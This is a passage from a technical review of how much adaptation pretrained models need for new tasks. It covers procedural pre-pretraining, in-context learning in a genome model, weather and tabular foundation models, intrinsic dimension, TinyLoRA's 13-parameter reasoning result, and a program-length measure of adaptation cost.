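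In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used simpler sequences and far fewer of them. In one type, a list of symbols is followed by the same list in order, and in another by the list without its repeats. After training on about 2 million such tokens, a small model needed only 55% of the usual web text, or 67% of the usual code, to reach the same loss. For mathematics, it needed 86% of the usual data after about 10 million procedural tokens. When they shuffled the procedural sequences before training small models on them, the benefit on a set of test tasks disappeared, so the order of the symbols matters.

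### Initial values again

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, raise an objection similar to the one about learning rates, and Tim Rocktäschel is an author of both critiques. They repeated one of the automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, where Lee and colleagues had reported 8.6%. They then reduced the spread of the random initial token embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model that hadn't been trained on automata by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models vanished. Lee and colleagues had compared their method with another way of setting the initial values and found that training on automata worked better, but that check didn't reveal this problem.

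Stern and colleagues also tested whether the first phase is worth its computation. With total computation fixed, it never improved text prediction. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them again helped more than any synthetic data they tried. When the first phase was added on top of the full training on text, it helped models that then saw 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with the best initial values the benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

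The evidence on larger models is more favourable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, starting with sequences of interleaved brackets. They scored the models on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. For models with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the brackets raised the average score by 1.6 points with one training dataset and 1.2 with another. With the second dataset, the model with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, and the one without scored 62.0 after 84 billion. A first phase on ordinary text made little difference. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain from the brackets was 0.6 points.

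These findings may be compatible, since better benchmark scores don't require better average prediction of text. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the initial values and ran most configurations only once. The method also seems fragile. According to Stern and colleagues, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reproduced an earlier gain from brackets but found it inconsistent across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. Removing repeats from a list was among the most useful exercises for Jiang and colleagues, but it lowered the benchmark average of Yamaguchi and colleagues' models by 7.2 points.

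### What carries over

Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for an early explanation of the gains from brackets, which was that they teach a model something like grammar because both have nested structure. Across 12 combinations of model size and training data, the brackets produced only one stable improvement on a test of grammatical judgement. All 12 improved on a test that requires repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, seven of them stably. The brackets, the automata and a second bracket language all helped, and all three require finding a particular earlier position in the sequence. Removing repeats requires only a record of which symbols have already appeared, which may be why it did so badly in their models.

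Experiments on very small models also suggest that models learn a reusable skill of looking things up. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to copy sequences, then fine-tuned them to find the value paired with a given marker in a long list. Accuracy reached 18.8% when they started from the whole copying model, and 99.0% when they kept only its attention layers and gave the rest random values. The attention layers had learned something reusable, while what the other layers had learned reduced accuracy. Lee and colleagues likewise lost most of their gain when they reset the attention layers after the automaton phase. For ordinary text, though, Jiang and colleagues got better results from keeping only the feedforward layers, which reduced the web text needed to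 42%.

Shinnick and colleagues also shuffled the learned parameters within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys any structure. Shuffling removed most of the benefit for looking up values and for addition, but part of the benefit for predicting language remained. This fits the result of Stern and colleagues. The lookup skill appears to be real, but some of the improvement on language probably comes from better initial values, which don't require automata.

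Even on the most favourable of these figures, a network trained on procedural data needs about two-fifths as much text as an untrained one. Such training may provide a better starting point for learning a language, but it doesn't produce a model that a small amount of adaptation could turn into a language model.

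## A genome model that infers rules from examples, and other scientific specialists

The experiments with photograph classifiers and GPT-2 all involved some training. Few-shot prompting adapts a model only through examples in its input, with no further training. Researchers have studied this kind of learning mostly in language models, and some attribute it to features of human language, such as sentences that repeat a structure with different words. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in Evo 2, a family of genome models from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA (A, C, G or T). The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. Its developers did not train it to learn from examples.

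### Rules about strings of eight bits

Each task is a rule that turns a string of eight zeros and ones into another such string, and none involves biology. Breslow and colleagues began with 30 basic operations, called primitives. Some rearrange the string, for instance by reversing it or rotating it by one place. Others flip bits, blank out half of the string, fill it with whichever bit is more common, or return the same answer whatever the input. A coding model, GPT-5-Codex, then wrote 100 rules, each made of one primitive or two in succession. A program checked that no two rules agree on all 256 possible inputs.

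A prompt contains 1 to 128 examples of a rule, then an input that is not among them. Each example is an input followed directly by its output, and a separator letter comes between examples. For every prompt, the software randomly picks which letters stand for zero, one and the separator, so the model can't rely on what a particular letter usually means in DNA.

Suppose that the rule is to flip every bit, and that A stands for zero, C for one and T for the separator. A prompt with two examples then consists of these parts:

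| Part | Bits | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First example, input | 01011100 | ACACCCAA |
| First example, output | 10100011 | CACAAACC |
| Second example, input | 00110101 | AACCACAC |
| Second example, output | 11001010 | CCAACACA |
| New input | 11100010 | CCCAAACA |

The model receives only the letters, as one unbroken sequence:

`ACACCCAACACAAACCTAACCACACCCAACACATCCCAAACA`

The correct continuation is AAACCCAC, and the answer counts only if all eight letters are right.

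For comparison, Breslow and colleagues gave the same problems to five of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, replacing the DNA letters with randomly chosen digits. They used the base versions, which have had no extra training in following instructions. The largest Qwen3 model they tested took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train, roughly comparable to the 2.25 × 10²⁴ for the largest Evo 2.

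They also compared both families with a guessing baseline, which ignores the new input and gives the most common answer in the examples. This baseline does surprisingly well because about a quarter of the correct answers are all zeros or all ones.

### From one example to 128

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 100 rules with eight prompts each. The standard errors are about 2 to 4 percentage points.

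| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
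| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.5 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

With one example, Evo 2 does far worse than the guessing baseline. Much of its accuracy comes from answers that are all zeros or all ones, which the models give too often when they have few examples. A single example also fits many rules. About 16% of the one-example answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 were wrong for the intended rule but right for another rule in the collection that fit the example. With eight examples, such mistakes fell below 1%.

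Accuracy then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. For the largest Evo 2, each doubling adds a little under four points on average. The guessing baseline does not improve, so the models must be using the new input and not just the frequency of the answers. The advantage over guessing becomes statistically significant at 16 examples for the largest Evo 2, 32 for the middle one and 64 for the smallest. The Qwen3 models reach significance consistently only at 128 examples, except the smallest, which never reaches it.

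With 128 examples, Evo 2 improves by about ten points from 1 to 7 billion parameters but doesn't improve further from 7 to 40 billion. Qwen3 improves with each increase in size.

These scores are low for the number of examples. There are only 256 possible inputs, so 128 examples cover half of them. In 90 of the 100 rules, every output bit is fixed, copies one input bit, or reverses one. A short program built for such rules could test the 18 possibilities for each output bit, and each example would eliminate about half of the wrong ones. A dozen examples would nearly always be enough, which would give the program an overall accuracy of about 90%. The program has the advantage of being designed for this form of rule, whereas Evo 2 has only the examples. Still, a score of 41% means that Evo 2 fails to infer many simple rules.

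### Which rules each family handles

Breslow and colleagues measured a rule's complexity by the number of input bits that can affect its output. Given 128 examples, the largest Qwen3 and Evo 2 models are both nearly perfect when no input bit matters, and they do about equally well when one bit matters. With four relevant bits, Qwen3 falls below 20% while Evo 2 stays above 40%. Evo 2 drops to about 20% when all eight bits matter.

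The families also succeed on different kinds of rule:

| Rule | Evo 2, 40 billion (%) | Qwen3, 14 billion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the string | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Flip every bit | 62.5 | 0 |
| Flip every bit, then blank the first half | 87.5 | 25 |
| Rotate left by one place, then flip every bit | 37.5 | 0 |
| Fill the string with its last bit, then shift right | 50 | 100 |
| Keep only the first and last bits, then shift right | 62.5 | 87.5 |

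Evo 2 does better at transforming whole strings, and Qwen3 does better at simple shifts and rules that require counting. For example, Qwen3 leads by 37.5 points on the rule that fills the string with the less common bit. Breslow and colleagues suggest that shifts may be hard for Evo 2 because inserting or deleting one letter can ruin an entire protein, so such changes are rare in DNA. But each rule had only eight prompts, so a 37.5-point lead is a difference of three answers, and comparisons on a single rule are unreliable. The two models also share seven of their ten best rules.

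The prompt format probably favours Evo 2, whose training data consist of long sequences made up of a few symbols. Qwen3 has seen few long runs of repeated digits. It scored only 12.5% at copying strings in this format, but it learns the task easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Its accuracy also rose sharply when the prompts used actual zeros and ones, but that change favours Qwen3, because its training data include material about bit strings. The choice of format, like the choice of learning rate in the GPT-2 experiments, can change which model looks more adaptable. Breslow and colleagues therefore treat their results as proof that Evo 2 can learn from examples, not as evidence that it does so better than Qwen3.

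### What the prompt can and cannot supply

The evidence for latent generality is still stronger here than in the digit experiments with image classifiers, where the frame may have supplied much of the ability. The longest prompts for Evo 2 contain about 2,200 letters, and nobody fitted them to improve the model's answers. An untrained network would continue such a prompt with arbitrary letters. The ability to answer correctly from the examples must therefore come from pretraining on DNA, and using it requires no further training.

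The lookup skill that small models learned from procedural data may explain part of this ability. Genomes contain many repeated sequences, and Breslow and colleagues cite earlier work in which genome models made predictions by copying from earlier in their input. But copying alone cannot flip the bits of a string that hasn't appeared before. Breslow and colleagues think that learning to predict any large body of richly patterned data can produce in-context learning, though they accept that language and DNA may share statistical features that help. Evo 2 combines attention with convolutional layers, so the ability doesn't seem to require a pure transformer.

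The results cover a narrow set of skills. Breslow and colleagues chose tasks that require no knowledge beyond the examples, so neither family would have an advantage. The experiment gives no evidence that Evo 2 can use language, make plans or answer questions about the world. A prompt can reveal a general ability to find patterns, but it would have to include any facts the model lacks.

Few-shot prompting also gave modest results on real DNA, even though that is Evo 2's own domain. The task was to decide whether a stretch of 251 letters of human DNA is a promoter, a region where cells begin to read a gene. The test left out promoters with the most obvious marker. Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256, where guessing gives 50%. When Breslow and colleagues shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model was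 using the labels.

### A weather model for smog and waves

Other scientific specialists perform much better after adaptation, on tasks closer to their training. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes Aurora, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. Aurora learned from more than a million hours of data, mostly about the weather, to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it takes its own predictions as input and repeats the step. Pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 data-centre graphics processors.

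Air quality forecasts have to account for chemical reactions and human emissions as well as the weather, and wave forecasts include quantities such as the height and direction of swell. Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora for each type of forecast and compared it with the conventional simulations that European forecasters run.

| | Air quality | Ocean waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning data | October 2017 to May 2022, plus coarser data for 2003 to 2021 | 2016 to 2021 |
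| Test data | May to November 2022 | 2022 |
| Aurora matched or beat the simulation | 74% of targets | 86% of targets |
| Aurora's error was at most 20% larger | 95% of targets | 96% of targets |

A target here is one quantity at one forecast time and, where relevant, one height in the atmosphere. Once fine-tuned, Aurora produces air quality forecasts roughly 50,000 times faster than the simulation.

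Adapting the model takes much more than a prompt. Bodnar and colleagues first trained the entire network on the new task, then trained small additions to its attention layers for longer forecasts. For waves, they also added inputs that mark where data are missing, since waves are undefined on land and under sea ice. They describe the computation required as modest. Each project took a small team of engineers four to eight weeks, compared with several years for a conventional forecasting system. They point out that this speed depends on data from decades of traditional research, work that the four to eight weeks do not include.

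Pretraining clearly helped. On every air quality target, the fine-tuned model beat a model trained from scratch, by 54% on average. For high-resolution weather forecasts, the average advantage was 25%. But *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) reports that Aurora's pretraining data already included some from the European air quality service. Air chemistry was therefore probably not new to Aurora, and the 54% may partly reflect earlier training on similar data.

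The tests also treated that service's estimates of past pollution as the correct answers, so they measure how well Aurora reproduces those estimates. *Fusing physics and AI enhances accuracy and diagnostic capabilities* reports a less favourable result from a separate test over China in 2023. Aurora's overall error for fine particles was similar to that of a conventional model, and the paper's own AI baseline beat both. A broad weather model adapted with little extra training can produce a competitive forecast without matching a model built for the purpose.

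### A model that fits new tables

TabPFN, a model for tables, adapts from examples in its input, as Evo 2 does, but its developers trained it specifically to do so. A hospital's table might have one row per patient, with columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient returned within a month. Given the completed rows and new rows that lack the last entry, TabPFN predicts the missing entries in a single pass through the network. Ordinary methods train a separate model on each table.

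Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, pretrained their model on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones. To make each table, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, passed random numbers through it, and recorded some of the results as columns. It also added common defects such as missing values. The model then learned to predict hidden entries from the rest of the table. Pretraining took two weeks on eight consumer graphics processors and doesn't have to be repeated for new tables.

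Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification tasks, TabPFN outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. On a scale where the best method for each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings. CatBoost, the strongest older method without tuning, averaged 0.752, though it still won on some datasets.

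The adaptation data are the labelled rows. Prior Labs, the company behind the model, has since raised the number of rows it can handle to 50,000 in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and to a million, with 200 columns, in *TabPFN-3* (2026). The advantage may not hold everywhere, though. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that older methods do equally well on some medical problems.

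TabPFN needs little adaptation, but for a different reason than Evo 2. Breslow and colleagues distinguish models that learn from examples without special training from models trained to do so, which often generalise poorly beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on. In one experiment they cite, a network trained to infer straight lines and cosine curves failed on combinations of the two. TabPFN specialises in tables, but it avoids much of this difficulty because the artificial tables it was trained on are so varied, and because data from medicine, banking and chemistry can all be put in a table. To forecast values over time, however, Prior Labs uses a specialised version, which ranks second on a standard benchmark.

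Biological models, too, seem easier to adapt to tasks that are close to their original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving data out of a biological model's training only modestly increased the adaptation needed for one capability.

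## How few parameters must change: from 200 to 13

Few-shot prompting changes no parameters, while full fine-tuning can change billions. Researchers have tried to find the fewest changes a new task requires. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced intrinsic dimension, the measure that most of this work builds on.

Their toy example has 1,000 parameters and ten requirements. The first hundred parameters must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. In each group, 99 parameters can take any value as long as the last one makes up the difference, so 990 of the 1,000 can vary freely. That leaves an intrinsic dimension of 10, one for each requirement.

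Nobody can list the requirements that a real network has to meet, so Li and colleagues measured the dimension by experiment. They trained a short list of d numbers, which controlled all D parameters of the network through the formula

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ is the full list of parameters and θ₀ holds their starting values. The short list z starts at zero, and P is a fixed D × d table of random numbers. If d is 2, training can move the parameters only along two random directions. In the toy example, ten directions give ten unknowns, just enough to solve the ten equations. For a network, the intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score the network gets when all its parameters can change. Li and colleagues chose 90% because the d needed for 100% varied widely with tiny differences in accuracy.

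| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
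| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which helps with intact digits but hurts when the pixels are shuffled. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorise them, which takes about 3.8 numbers per label. The size of the network hardly affects the intrinsic dimension. Across 20 fully connected networks for MNIST, the number of parameters varied 24-fold and the intrinsic dimension only 1.33-fold.

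The measured dimension also depends on the choice of directions. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) describes choosing them by analysing how the parameters move during training, which made the dimension about ten times smaller than with random directions. But P then contains some of the information learned during training, and the count of d numbers doesn't include it.

### Two hundred parameters after pretraining

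The networks in the table started from random parameters. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta made the same measurement with θ₀ set to the parameters of a pretrained language model. In one of their tasks, MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs and QQP has about 363,000.

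| Model | Intrinsic dimension, MRPC | Intrinsic dimension, QQP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These figures include one number per layer that scales the random changes there. Without those, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 numbers for MRPC.

The target is less demanding than it sounds, because a model can reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score with less than 90% of the improvement over a trivial baseline. About two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%, which is only about halfway from 67% to 85%.

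The evidence that pretraining lowers the dimension is better. Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension kept falling, although pretraining never used data from those tasks. Harder tasks had higher dimensions throughout. The dimension also tended to be lower for larger pretrained models, whereas size made little difference for the networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch. The comparison across sizes is rough because it used existing models that also differed in training data and methods.

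A low dimension may also help to explain why fine-tuning on a few thousand examples works on new cases. A short list of numbers can't memorise many examples, so if it fits them, it has probably found a pattern. Aghajanyan and colleagues proved a bound of this kind:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + a constant × √(d/m),

where m is the number of training examples. The size of the full model doesn't appear in it. But the bound covers only models that people train through the short list, and without a value for the constant it gives no usable figure.

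### From low-rank adaptation to TinyLoRA

Random directions are awkward to use with large models. For RoBERTa-Large, a full table P with 1,000 directions would take up 1.42 terabytes, and Aghajanyan and colleagues had to use a compact substitute. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a more practical restriction. The parameters of a layer form a rectangular table, or matrix, W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

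W′ = W + AB.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single column of 4,096 numbers and B is a single row of 4,096. Each entry of AB is one number from A times one from B, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Rank 8 takes eight times as many, 65,536, which is 0.4% of the layer's parameters.

A large model has hundreds of such layers. According to Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, rank 1 still means about 3 million trained numbers for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They designed a smaller version, TinyLoRA, with the formula

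W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W, which finds the input and output directions along which the layer acts most strongly. TinyLoRA keeps only the top two of each, so an update can change only how two inputs feed two outputs, and a 2 × 2 grid of numbers describes it. This grid is a weighted sum of fixed random grids, P₁ to Pᵤ, and training adjusts only the weights, v₁ to vᵤ. Li and colleagues used the same kind of random projection in a much larger space. Many layers can share the same weights, so an update to the whole model can be as small as a single number.

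### Thirteen parameters and grade-school mathematics

Morris and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. The main task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that includes 7,500 for training. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions and a program rewards those with the right final answer.

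Their algorithm, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt out of four is correct, it scores about +1.7 and the others score about −0.6. Training then makes the correct solution more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

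They also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions word by word.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning (%) | Supervised training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to learn every detail of the given solutions, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A reward carries much less information, all of it about whether the model succeeded.

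Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another, which is that the supervised model learned from solutions it hadn't written, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide some evidence that it does in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a small TinyLoRA update on a stronger model's word-by-word assessment of the updated model's own text. On mathematics, this produced 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning over the same number of steps. Detailed feedback can therefore work well with a tiny update, at least when it concerns the model's own attempts.

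### Why the same model starts at both 76% and 88%

Morris and colleagues list a different starting score on GSM8K, 88.2%, under the same model name in a table of further experiments. The caption attributes the untrained and fully trained rows to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The seven figures in the untrained row are identical to those *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training. The 88.2% therefore belongs to a different model from the one named in the table.

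The origin of the 76% is less clear. It may come from testing the Instruct model with a particular prompt and way of reading off its answers. The table also lists exactly 76.0% for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, so a mix-up is possible.

Neither figure seems to show the model at its best. The developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6% on GSM8K for the released 7B-Instruct model, about what Morris and colleagues reached by training 13 parameters. It gives 75.5% on MATH, a set of harder problems, while Morris and colleagues reached 74.6% with 13 parameters on a 500-problem selection from that test. Differences in testing make these comparisons inexact, but much of the gain from 76% to 91% may come from getting the model to do under one test procedure what it already did under another. The 95% reached with 120 parameters is harder to explain this way.

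In *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, an outside reader, kaitchup, read the improvement as going from about 88% to 91% and called the experiments "interesting but incomplete". If the model started at 88.2%, the usual definition of intrinsic dimension would also be useless here. Full training reaches 91.7% in the same table, so the model would already have 96% of the full score before adaptation, and its intrinsic dimension at the 90% threshold would be zero.

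### Whether the model already had the skill

Morris and colleagues raise two objections to their own result. Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, and the knowledge may already be in the parameters, so that training only changes the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. The developers of Qwen2.5 removed training text that overlapped with test questions, but their filter detected only long stretches of shared wording, so it could miss rephrased problems.

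Other models respond much less. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and that Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama to reach the same score. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the comparison more broadly, with 2,098 training runs on ten models. Updates of four or fewer parameters again helped Qwen2.5-7B. Updates of that size changed the scores of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek by at most 1.9 points, although LoRA at rank 32 raised Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K.

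These models can learn the task, but not by changing only a handful of parameters. When Zeng and colleagues applied full reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral went from 21.2% to 75.0%. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B's answers included checking and subgoals before any such training, and that this changed little during it. In a larger Mistral model, the share of answers with checking and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about half. The simplest reading is that Qwen needed only a small adjustment to do more of what it already did, whereas the others had more to learn.

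A measure of latent generality is partly meant to detect skills the model already has. As with the 12-bit adaptation of digit classifiers, the ability must come almost entirely from the pretrained model. But Qwen's developers had trained it heavily on mathematics, and the test was also mathematics. The 13-parameter result is evidence that the model needs little adjustment for a task close to its training. It doesn't show how much adjustment unrelated tasks would need, and Morris and colleagues limit their findings to mathematical reasoning.

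### What 26 bytes leave out

At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Finding their values took far more. Morris and colleagues used 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the collection:

7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 attempts.

Each attempt earns a reward of one or zero, which carries at most one bit, so the training signal contained up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times the size of the update. The real amount is lower because predictable rewards carry less information. At a steady success rate of 90%, it would be about 42,000 bits.

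In a single run, generating all those solutions also takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if they average 300 tokens each, not counting the computation that adjusts the parameters. For each update size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each and reported the best rate, so each reported result took 21 runs and up to 1.9 million attempts.

The effort needed to find an update of a given size also depends on the search method. Kulkarni and colleagues looked for equally small updates without computing gradients. Their program puts a candidate set of parameter values into the model, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next candidate. For the same number of attempts, this took about 30% of the computation of GRPO training. When the model always picked its most probable next token, the new search passed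 GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts on average, roughly a fiftieth of the 101,000 that GRPO used.

The content of the training data also matters. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K with supervised learning. They kept the problems the same but varied how the solutions were written, and for each style they looked for the smallest LoRA update that reached the same accuracy on the training set.

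| Form of the training solutions | Trained parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy on new GSM8K problems (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 5,246 | 14.9 |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 | 44.6 |
| One or two sentences | 3.9 | 59.0 |
| Full reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.1 | 67.5 |

The answer-only figure exceeds the size of the model because LoRA at full rank uses two large matrices for each one it adjusts. Written reasoning reduces the count about 2,500-fold, but a 27-billion-parameter model had to produce that reasoning first, and the count doesn't include that work.

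A count of changed parameters is therefore a measure of storage. A company can use it to work out how many customised versions of a model it can keep in memory, or how much data it has to send to update one. The count is a poor guide to how hard the update is to produce. Anyone who has the 13 numbers can apply them at once, but finding a comparable update for a new task may take thousands of checked problems and a great deal of computation. Converting parameters into bits puts them in the same unit as data and prompts, but still leaves out the work of finding the update.

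### A guarantee that depends on size alone

For one purpose, it is right to ignore the search. Zhu and colleagues extended the idea behind the bound of Aghajanyan and colleagues to reinforcement learning, and in July 2026 obtained the first useful guarantees of this kind for language models with billions of parameters. Leaving out some small terms, their formula is

score on new problems ≥ score on training problems − √(0.69 × bits / 2m),

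where "bits" is the compressed size of the update and m is the number of training problems. The formula holds with 95% confidence, however one found the update. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a difference between the capacity used during search and the capacity charged to the bound.

They trained a teacher, a copy of Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 LoRA update. They then trained a second copy, the student, to imitate the teacher through a TinyLoRA update with 16 numbers in each of 249 layers, or 3,984 in all. They rounded every number to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The teacher and the student each produced 102,400 attempts in the process.

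The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed scores were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured scores and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The largest improvement was on database queries, where the original model scored about 5%. That test requires a strict output format, so some of the 51 points may come from learning the format.

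These guarantees depend heavily on large training sets. For mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems give a penalty of 7.7 points before the smaller terms. The same formula gives about 10 points for the 208 bits and 7,500 problems of Morris and colleagues. That penalty is small enough to guarantee some improvement if the model really started at 76%, but not if it started at 88%.

The guarantees cover only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. For other kinds, Zhu and colleagues tested the students directly and calculated separate bounds. The student trained on mathematics did best, and its guaranteed score on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the original model's. The student trained on database queries had a guaranteed score on mathematics 4.0 points below the original's. Both the mathematics and the general-knowledge tests require the final answer in a marked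 box, so part of the 25.9-point gain may come from learning that format.

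## Adaptation measured as the length of a program

Prompts, training examples and changed parameters are hard to compare because people count them in different units. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) treat each as part of a computer program and compare the programs' lengths in bits. With their definitions, we can measure adaptation more precisely and see more easily what such a measure leaves out.

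### The shortest program for a task

The definitions build on Kolmogorov complexity, an idea from the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. One line of code prints a million zeros, so that string has low complexity. A record of a million coin flips has no pattern, so the shortest program for it is almost certainly about as long as the record.

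A machine learning task has many possible inputs, and a useful solution can make some mistakes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a task as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, for example, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at target performance d is

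C(T, d) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T.

This program has to contain everything it needs. To solve 90% of word problems, it would have to handle English, plan a solution and calculate, so it is presumably very long. A second definition lets the program use a pretrained model M for free:

C(T, d | M) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T when it can read M's parameters.

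This is an adaptation cost in bits. The information that M holds about the task is the difference between the two:

I(T, d; M) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | M).

Suppose the shortest program for some task is 10 billion bits long, and access to a model cuts that to 5,000 bits. The model then holds just under 10 billion bits of information about the task. Apart from small constants, this amount is never negative, because a program doesn't have to use the model. It also can't exceed the length of the model's shortest description, because a program without access to the model could include that description.

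A model M is adaptable to a task T at performance d within an adaptation budget of b bits if C(T, d | M) is at most b. The range of tasks that meet this condition is the model's latent generality.

### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

In the experiments, every program is a Python script that loads a model, adapts it and answers the test questions. The programs differ in the data they carry:

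- A prompt program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and places them before each question.
- A data program contains training examples. It fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- An adapter program contains the trained numbers of a LoRA update, at 16 bits each in the standard version.

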